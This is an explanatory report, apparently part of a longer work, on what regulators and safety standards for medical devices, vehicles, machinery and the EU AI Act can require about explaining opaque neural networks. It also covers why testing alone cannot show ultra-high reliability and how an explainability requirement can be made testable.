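The joint principles of the US, Canadian and UK medical-device regulators are mainly about transparency. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the version on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, defines transparency as the degree to which relevant audiences receive clear, appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic here means how the device reached an output or the basis for a decision. Explainability is the degree to which someone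 can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

The regulators consider it valuable to share a device's logic when that information is easy to understand and, in their words, "when available". If nobody knows the logic of the scan reader's network, the manufacturer has nothing to share and has not departed from the principles. A manufacturer with a readable model would therefore have more to disclose than one with an opaque network.

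The regulators also recommend disclosing known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, and patient groups that are poorly represented in the data. A hospital could then learn that the scan reader's data included few patients under 40, even though nobody could say which features of a lung image it uses.

None of this is compulsory. The FDA presents the principles as considerations, and the UK regulator, MHRA, labels its edition, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), "guidance". The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software gives more detail on what an application should contain, and suggests including a model card, a short summary of a model's characteristics, performance and limitations.

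The binding US rules mostly concern performance. For radiological software that both detects and helps diagnose suspicious findings, federal regulations require a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and main components. The manufacturer must also show that people reading the images perform better with the software than without it. A description of the network's layers could satisfy the first requirement without explaining why the software flagged any particular finding. The FDA had authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled devices by 2025, mostly for radiology.

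US law does give manufacturers a reason to make software explainable in one situation. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the exemption gives the scan reader's manufacturer no reason to make the network more explainable.

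### The safety case in British hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England also has its own mandatory clinical-safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use them, such as hospitals. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard with its controls and supporting evidence, and a clinical safety case, which gives the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

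An assessor can therefore insist that the hazard log covers missed cancers and that the evidence supports the proposed controls, but the standards give no basis for insisting on an explanation in itself. Gigiu (2025) notes in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the standards call for transparency about the process but do not define interpretability for AI systems.

Gigiu, an independent researcher, proposes adding explainability checkpoints to the existing documents. The NHS does not require these checkpoints. The examples in the last column apply the proposal to the scan reader.

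| Stage | Document | Proposed evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Global explanations | Maps from many scans often highlight a hospital's marker |
| Verification | Clinical risk management file | Local explanations and altered examples | Engineers erase the marker and see whether the flag disappears |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Tests of explanations with clinicians | Radiologists read scans with and without the maps |
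| Risk control | Clinical safety case | A summary linking explanations to safety arguments | The manufacturer argues that the marker no longer affects the output |
| Monitoring in use | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes in explanations over time | The highlighted regions move after the hospital buys a new scanner |

The altered examples are the strongest part, because they test the network directly. Monitoring the maps could also be useful, since a hospital may not learn for months or years which patients had cancer. A sudden change in the maps could alert the hospital to a problem sooner, although a change in the images might alter the maps without making the network less accurate.

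Gigiu also suggests using local explanations to check whether the model's reasoning agrees with clinical expectations, although such agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A simulated sepsis warning system shows how to fill in the framework's documents, but it doesn't test whether the checkpoints catch hazards that ordinary testing misses.

### Road vehicles

A network trained to recognize pedestrians would be regulated quite differently from the same kind of network trained to recognize tumours. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no authority approves the design before sale. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, the two main documents on the safety of AI in vehicles, are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

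ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but which ranks below one. It extends the approaches of two older standards to AI components. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault because the system is not good enough for the situation, as when a pedestrian-detection network overlooks someone carrying a large mirror.

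Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component and builds an assurance argument that the component meets them. One requirement might be to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain. The evidence would include data quality, test results and measures for monitoring the component in use. Saliency maps might help engineers understand why the component misses pedestrians, but the argument could succeed without them because the requirement concerns detection.

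UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It centers on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must address long lists of topics. An independent assessor examines the result. The standard does not require a particular technology or set a minimum level of on-road performance.

It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that could show that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the network misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. The fleet should then record about five misses or fewer in 500,000 encounters. If it records twelve, the manufacturer has to revisit the claim, whether or not anyone can explain the misses. Engineers would probably need to understand the misses to fix them.

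An assessor working from a safety case has the strongest grounds to ask how a network works when the manufacturer's argument depends on the answer. For example, if the manufacturer argues that the network is safe because it recognizes people by their outline, the assessor can demand evidence that it does. If the argument rests instead on test results and a conventional emergency braking system, the assessor can challenge those but has little ground for asking how the network recognizes people.

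### Machinery and functional safety

In machinery design, "functional safety" is the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly. For example, a sensor that stops a press when a hand enters it performs a safety function. IEC 61508 is the basic standard for such systems. Its 2010 edition, written long before today's neural networks, advises against using AI to correct faults at any of its four safety levels except the lowest.

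*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It classifies AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it.

| Class | Can engineers use existing standards? | Possible example |
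|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A small decision tree with known thresholds |
| II | Not fully, but additional methods can provide the missing assurance | A network with extensive statistical testing and a conventional monitor |
| III | No, and no suitable additional methods are known | A network for which no available test or monitor gives enough assurance |

The class depends on the methods available as well as on the technology, so a network could move from Class III to Class II if someone invents a better way to verify it.

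A separate scale classifies how AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, engineers use AI to develop the safety function. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because the two are sufficiently separated.

If a network that watches the area around a press through a camera alone decides when to stop the press, it is at level A, and a Class III network would be unacceptable. If a conventional light barrier stops the press and the network only counts finished parts on a separate computer, it is at level D and needs no functional safety requirements of its own. The manufacturer's change to the surrounding design makes the opaque network acceptable, much as EASA's safety net would.

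TR 5469 treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk. An opaque network is not automatically in Class III, because other methods may provide enough assurance. Assessors cannot enforce any of this, because TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements.

Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to include requirements as well as guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives the guidance a scope very close to that of the technical report. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the series as under development.

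### Three demands in the EU AI Act

Unlike these voluntary documents, the AI Act is binding law. Three of its articles, often described as explainability requirements, differ in what they provide and to whom.

| Article | Who must act | Who benefits | What the beneficiary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider, the company that develops the system | Deployer, the organization that uses it | A system transparent enough for its output to be interpreted and used properly, with instructions |
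| 14 | Mainly the provider | The people who oversee the system | The ability to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by certain decisions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 of the final Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", but the Act, like the 2021 proposal, does not define "interpret". The requirement could mean that a hospital must be able to find out why the scan reader flagged a patient or, closer to NIST's definition, that the hospital needs to know what a flag means.

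The share of the network's flags that are correct depends on how common lung cancer is among the patients scanned. In a screening programme where 1% of people have lung cancer, 10,000 scans would include 100 cancers. The network would flag 94 of them, along with 792 of the 9,900 people without cancer, so only about 11% of its 886 flags would be correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, the same number of scans would produce 940 correct flags and 720 wrong ones, so about 57% would be correct.

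These figures are enough for a doctor to interpret, in NIST's sense, a flag. The rest of Article 13 makes it difficult to insist on more. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This suggests that a system need not have this ability, although an assessor could still argue that a particular use is impossible without it.

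Article 14 can require more of the design. The overseer must be able to disregard the output and to interpret it correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools. Suppose the scan reader shows only the word "suspicious" and the radiologist sees nothing wrong. She is free to override it, but she doesn't know where to look again. An assessor could reasonably ask the provider to mark the suspicious region, because that would help her decide whether to override the output. The mark wouldn't explain what the network saw there.

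Article 86 covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A patient who waited a long time because of such a system could ask the hospital to explain the decision if it significantly affected her in a way she believes harmed her. The hospital might answer that the system gave her a low score and that a nurse agreed because her oxygen level was normal. This would explain the hospital's decision, but might not explain why the network gave her a low score.

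Nannini and colleagues trace part of the Act's background to guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. The group used another term, "explicability", to cover a system's purpose and capabilities as well as its decisions. The Act likewise addresses these concerns through several duties.

### Which products, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postpones Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The later date applies to the scan reader if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally would.

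The postponement does not mention Article 86, so that article formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. So it is doubtful that anyone can use the article before then.

Products already on sale are treated more leniently. If the manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of the scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Articles 13 and 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. Redesigning the network to fix a serious fault might end this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

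Some duties may also be reduced for medical devices, because the Commission can limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where a product law gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the amendment, lists medical devices among the sectors this mechanism covers.

Articles 13 and 14 of the Act affect cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain rules for those sectors. EASA's proposals are part of that process. The July amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganizing manufacturers' obligations rather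 than removing them, but the effect depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component. A network meant to make a robot faster does not count merely because it is inside a machine, but it does count if its failure would endanger people, for example by making the robot's arm hit someone.

The Machinery Regulation contains a requirement that is closer to explainability than those in most texts that use the word. Where relevant, an autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". Such machines must also allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machinery safety.

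An assessor could ask a robot's manufacturer to show operators a message such as "Slowing down: person in marked zone". The regulation does not specify whether the message must give the real reason the robot slowed down. It is also debatable whether a network with frozen weights has "self-evolving behaviour". If it does not, this duty would not apply to many of the opaque networks for which an explanation would be useful.

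### The missing standards

Article 13 leaves assessors to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means. Harmonised standards are supposed to make such phrases precise. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August.

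One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the EU's official journal on 19 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organizes its work, so it does not settle how much a hospital must understand about a system that reads scans.

The standards most relevant to that question are still drafts. Logging, transparency and human oversight have separate drafts, but none of the major European projects that Portail Qualité lists is specifically about explainability. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the transparency draft is not limited to any sector, so the same text would have to work for software that reads medical scans and software that sorts job applications. The oversight draft has the same general scope, and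 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates its English version to September 2026.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided to let certain drafts skip the final vote if members support them in an earlier consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional procedure, which defers comments from the consultation to the next version. A member could therefore object to a definition and still see it published unchanged.

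Machinery manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until equivalent ones exist under the Machinery Regulation. In the longer term, the Commission must request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Such standards could give medical-device assessors and AI assessors the same definition of transparency for the first time.

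### What an assessor could ask of the scan reader

Suppose an assessor learns that most of the cancer scans used to train a network came from one hospital, which prints its name in the corner. She suspects that the network has learned to recognize the name. The table shows what she could require under each set of rules. Vehicle and machinery rules would not apply to a network that reads scans, so those rows concern the same kind of network trained to detect people.

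| Rules | What she could require | What she could not require on these rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Tests on scans from other hospitals, and proof that radiologists do better with the network | A reason for each flag |
| Joint transparency principles | Nothing, but she could recommend disclosing the gap in the data | The network's logic |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | An entry in the hazard log and evidence that the controls work | Gigiu's explainability checkpoints |
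| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, if a contract requires them | Evidence for every claim in the manufacturer's safety argument | A particular explanation method |
| TR 5469 | Nothing, but she could use its classes to question the design | Any change to the design |
| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | A comprehensible account of planned actions, if the machine has "self-evolving behaviour" | A full account of how the network detects people |
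| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from August 2028 | Information about what a flag means, and a design that lets radiologists overrule it | Probably not a model that people can understand from its structure |

The AI Act would also let an assessor ask for access to the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking compliance had failed. She could then inspect the scan reader's parameters, but she still couldn't tell from them how it reaches its results. Erasing the hospital's name from a thousand scans and running them again would be a better test of her suspicion than reading the weights.

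A patient whose cancer the network missed would have fewer options. Article 86 would not normally help, because it covers uses listed in Annex III, and the scan reader is high-risk because it is a medical device. EU data protection law entitles people to information about certain fully automated decisions, but in most hospitals a radiologist makes the final decision. The patient would have a stronger claim if the hospital let the network clear scans by itself. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so a plausible reason that the system never used would not be enough.

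## When an explanation counts as safety evidence

An assessor who can ask for an explanation still has to decide what it would prove. The usual argument for requesting one is that certifiers must have evidence before they approve a product, and testing alone cannot show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. The rest of the evidence has to come from understanding the design. On this view, nobody should approve a model that people cannot understand.

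The claim about testing is correct for the most critical systems, though much depends on how often people use them. The inference from "understanding the design" to "understanding the model" is weaker, because engineers can learn a lot about a design without understanding the network inside it.

### How much testing can show

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program as a sealed unit that receives inputs and occasionally gives a wrong answer. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

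$$e^{-\lambda t}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The table applies this formula to the FAA's limits for each class of failure.

| Failure rate per hour | Class of failure | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
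| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. If one failure occurs during the test, the hours needed rise by more than half.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. Observers who want to claim more than this must have had strong grounds for thinking the program reliable before the test. In one example, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a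 million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

An understanding of the design might justify such a belief, but a company's record is a poor substitute. If its methods have produced ten successful products in a row, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far too low for a system whose failure could destroy an aircraft. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

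### Why the diversion aid is easier to test

These figures assume software that runs continuously, like a flight control system. Butler and Finelli also calculate how long testing would take for slower systems, assuming a tenth of a second per test and a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing would take more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles a single input a month.

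Suppose crews consult the diversion aid once in every 1,000 flight hours. A limit of one bad recommendation in 10 million flight hours then means one in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 test cases without an error would support a claim that the aid meets this limit. A computer could run them in an afternoon, but experts would have to decide which airport was right in each case. At ten minutes a case, they would need 5,000 hours, or 500,000 hours for the catastrophic limit.

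Littlewood and Strigini describe the same shift in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible, so the main doubts are now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the method for judging the answers is right. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit varies between systems.

At level C, the highest that EASA currently allows for neural networks, the aid could give one bad recommendation in 100 uses, and 300 representative cases without an error would be enough evidence that it met this limit. The argument from the limits of testing is therefore weakest at the levels where EASA allows networks today. It would be much stronger if the agency allowed them at levels A and B.

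### Evidence from outside the network

An applicant who cannot test enough might install three networks and use the majority output. How much this helps depends on whether the networks fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that if three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

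Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

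This problem could be severe in networks trained on the same data. If three diversion networks are each wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in only 0.03% of cases. But if all the errors occur in fog, which makes up 2% of cases, and each network is wrong half the time in fog, then at least two will be wrong in half the foggy cases. That is 1% of all cases, so the vote is no better than a single network.

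Simple conventional code can add more, because people can examine all of it. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article mentions systems with two channels, one of which is simple enough that it may be perfect. Suppose the network recommends too short a runway in one case in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the filter for short runways has no faults. A bad recommendation can reach the crew only if the network errs and the filter is faulty, so the chance is at most 1 in 100,000. Getting this figure requires understanding the filter but not the network.

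Formal verification can also prove exact properties of an opaque network, but neither a filter nor a proof covers the judgement that nobody could write down as rules. If the applicant can't test that judgement enough either, the remaining options are to limit the harm it can do, rely on the crew to catch mistakes, or find out how the model makes the judgement.

### What a chart can prove

A test result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The same standard applies to explanations. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the diversion network favours busy airports in fog. An explanation tool reveals this fault in 60% of the networks that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls by half:

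$$\frac{0.2\times0.4}{0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.9}=0.10$$

If the tool raises an alarm, the chance of a fault rises to 60%, and engineers can check for one by changing the number of runways. But a tool that draws the same chart whatever the network has learned leaves that chance at 20%, however convincing the chart looks.

An applicant who submits a chart that shows no faults as evidence should therefore also submit the tool's detection rate and false alarm rate. Engineers can measure both by planting known faults in some networks and running the tool on networks with and without them.

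### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. She argues that an explanation can never match a black box completely, because it would then be an equivalent model that people could use instead. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanations to distrust.

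A model built to explain a program can closely match the program's predictions and still misrepresent how the program makes them. Programs that predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data studied. An explanatory model that uses race could reproduce these predictions well and wrongly suggest that the original program uses race as an input.

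This argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. An explanation such as "Runway length affected this ranking" identifies only one factor, so it can be true without being complete.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions by much more than 1%. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, almost three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

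Her evidence mainly concerns data with meaningful features. Runway length, wind and fuel fit that description much better than the pixels of a lung scan do, so the applicant for the diversion aid should at least try the points table. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Such a proof would be nearly impossible, since there is always another model to try. A certifier could more reasonably require the applicant to build a serious interpretable alternative and report how much worse it performs.

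Some medical ethicists reply that accuracy should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several authors have called the priority given to interpretability a potential "lethal prejudice".

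Hatherley and his co-authors disagree. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. For example, a system that detects more cancers on scans does not save lives if radiologists ignore its results.

The comparison with drugs works when a trial can measure the risk. A trial with several hundred patients can establish fairly well that the scan reader misses 6 cancers in 100, but no trial of that size could detect a fault that kills someone once in 10 million hours. Trials also leave the problem of setting safety requirements. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Jia, McDermid and colleagues, points out that when people cannot tell what a model has learned, they struggle to write concrete safety requirements for it and often use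 human performance as the standard instead.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is an important black box problem. Her challenge is useful because it requires certifiers to state why they want to understand a model. They may be able to find out directly whether the network favours busy airports by experimenting with altered inputs, but predicting its behaviour in conditions that nobody can test may require understanding the model.

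### What practitioners say

For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Some wanted certifiers to treat models as black boxes and test them on data that only the certifier holds. Others expected certifiers to insist that developers understand their models in depth.

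Interviewees also noted that safety arguments usually depend on causes, whereas trained models learn correlations. They valued explainable AI for finding errors and supporting audits, but said that safety engineers did not know the tools and that the tools could not establish a safety claim on their own. Only two of the 36 interviewees were certification engineers, and the study doesn't report how many people held each view.

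For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed a more specialized group of 15 experts on explainable AI and certification between January and March 2024. They recruited all 15 from their own professional networks, and all had ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviewees had successfully used explanation methods to find errors and check whether a model was plausible, but many doubted that the methods helped end users. SHAP was popular because it is free and easy to use, although its users were sceptical of its reliability.

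The experts disagreed about the role of explanation methods in certification. Some expected the methods to have little influence, either because performance thresholds would be enough or because the methods could never be robust or comprehensive enough. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, wanted them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all thought that explainability could not really be measured, or at least not without user studies.

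Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. A manufacturer using explanation tools could submit false evidence without knowing it. Another interviewee said that testers normally use one test case to represent a class of similar inputs, but that with a neural network it is hard to know which inputs are similar.

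Fresz and colleagues do not expect that more interviews would have changed their findings. That is a bold claim to base on 15 people drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but the point about incorrect evidence doesn't depend on how many people made it. It also applies to existing guidance. Fresz and colleagues report that the vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing interpretability to show that a model relies on relevant data. A manufacturer can use such an analysis as a pass/fail test, but if the explanation is wrong, a pass does little to show that the model relies on relevant data.

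### An assurance case for interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument in which the applicant must state what an explanation is meant to achieve. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The supporting claims concern the method, the context and the format. Ward and Habli illustrate them with DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease, in which one network turns a retinal scan into a tissue map and a second makes a diagnosis from the map.

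| Claim | Eye-disease system | Diversion aid |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sufficiently interpretable in context | Clinicians can follow the logic of the whole system | Crews can tell why one airport ranks above another |
| The method explains the right thing | The two steps resemble clinicians' own procedure | The message compares the top two airports |
| The method is faithful enough | The second network works from the map | Changing the named factor reverses the ranking |
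| The explanation comes at the right time | With each diagnosis | With each recommendation |
| It is available in the right setting | The clinic | The cockpit |
| It reaches the right audience | Retinal clinicians | Line pilots |
| It has the right format | A tissue map of a kind that clinicians already use | One short sentence |

Ward and Habli consider the eye-disease system's explanation faithful by definition, because the system's structure is its own explanation. This is true of the division into two steps, but neither network is interpretable. A clinician can check the map the first network produces without knowing why the second network drew its conclusion from it. The map is therefore good evidence that clinicians can catch some mistakes in the first step, but much weaker evidence that they understand the diagnosis.

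The pattern also ends at the claim "sufficiently interpretable", so the applicant must connect that claim to safety. The connection depends on the project. Ward notes in separate guidance, *Interpretability requirements*, that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot permit an accident and must predict the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, of which evidence about a model's internal mechanisms is only one. The others include field data, formal methods and expert judgement.

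### Whether explanations improve reliance

If the safety argument depends on the crew catching bad recommendations, the applicant has to show that explanations help them do it. The experimental evidence is mixed. DARPA's studies and the experiment that Broniatowski cites both suggest that explanations can make users perform worse.

Ward and Habli cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that faithful explanations, which closely match a model's outputs, can still mislead users about the model. Several very different explanations may match the outputs equally well, and a dishonest supplier could pick the most reassuring one.

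The choice of measure can hide harm caused by explanations. Suppose crews fly 100 simulated diversions without explanations from a decision aid and 100 with them, and the aid recommends a bad airport 10 times in each set.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Bad recommendations accepted, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with the aid | 84% | 96% |
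| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 86% | 90% |

With explanations, crews agree with the aid more often and make more correct decisions overall, but they also accept twice as many bad airports. Reporting only the averages would hide this and make the explanations look successful. Accepting a bad recommendation could lead to the loss of the aircraft, whereas rejecting a good one may waste some fuel and time. A certifier should therefore ask for the two kinds of error to be reported separately.

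When and how users see an explanation may matter too. Several experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues complained that researchers ignore the time and effort an explanation takes, whereas professionals such as doctors usually want one only in particular cases. One proposal in the literature is to make users engage with the explanation before they see the recommendation, but a cockpit crew may not have time for this.

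### Rewriting "the system shall be explainable"

Under the requirement suggested earlier for the diversion aid, nine out of ten pilots must be able to predict the effect of a change within ten seconds. That is a weak pass mark if the applicant tests only ten pilots. Even if just 70% of all pilots could do it, a group of ten would pass about 15% of the time. The requirement also doesn't include a way to check that the display accurately represents the network.

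A fuller version could look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement for the diversion aid |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The crew accepts an unsuitable airport because they cannot see what the recommendation depends on |
| Audience | Line pilots qualified on the aircraft who have had the standard training and did not help develop the aid |
| Object | Why the network ranks the first airport above the second |
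| Content | The display gives the factor that needs the smallest change, relative to its range in the ODD, to reverse the two airports, and the value at which they reverse. It may show "no single factor" in at most 5% of cases |
| Timing | The message appears within one second of the ranking |
| Faithfulness test | In 3,000 independent cases, at least 300 of them in fog, engineers set the factor just past the displayed value and then just short of it, and rerun the installed network. The ranking must reverse the first time and stay the same the second time, in every case |
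| Comprehension test | Each of 46 pilots answers ten yes-or-no questions about whether a change would reverse the ranking, with ten seconds for each. At least 45 pilots must get nine or more right |
| Reliance test | In a simulator, randomly chosen crews fly with or without the message, and some recommendations are bad. Crews with the message must accept a smaller share of the bad ones, by a margin that chance would produce less than 5% of the time |
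| Changes | Engineers repeat the faithfulness test whenever they retrain the network |

A message might read, "A ranks above B because of runway length. B would rank above A if A's runway were shorter than 2,600 metres." The earlier crosswind message would still fail. If the network favoured busy airports in fog, the display might show the number of runways as the reason, and the crew could recognize that as a poor reason in that weather.

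The smallest-change rule prevents the applicant from choosing the most respectable factor when several could reverse the ranking. If all 3,000 faithfulness cases pass, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of messages are wrong, or about 1% in fog. For the cases with no single factor, engineers must separately search each factor's range for a value that reverses the ranking.

If at most one of 46 pilots fails, the applicant can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such pilots would pass. A pilot who guessed every answer would have about a 1% chance of getting nine right.

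Leue and colleagues provide a checklist for finding gaps in such a requirement. They list nine requirements under the general demand for explainability, including understandability, presentation, content, correctness, timing and scope. Their two conditions for an explanation, correctness and a measurable contribution to understanding, correspond to the faithfulness and comprehension tests.

Their list needs some changes before a certifier can use it. They want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system, but nobody has a simpler correct model of how the network weighs airports, so the test uses the installed network. They also want the system to be able to vary the timing and scope of its explanations, but a cockpit message that always appears at the same moment is easier to test and for crews to learn. The list contains no pass marks, so these have to be based on the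 hazard and the consequences of a mistake.

Meeting this requirement would support one claim in the assurance case, that the message helps crews notice some bad recommendations. It would not show how the network behaves in general, so the applicant would still need the wider tests, the runway filter and monitoring of the ODD. Engineers and accident investigators would need separate requirements that cover different objects and allow more time.

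The points table could meet the same requirement with much less work. Engineers could calculate directly from the points the value at which two airports swap ranks, and use established methods to verify the code that displays it. If the table's recommendations were about as good as the network's, the applicant would have a practical reason to choose the table, even though no rule forbids the network.
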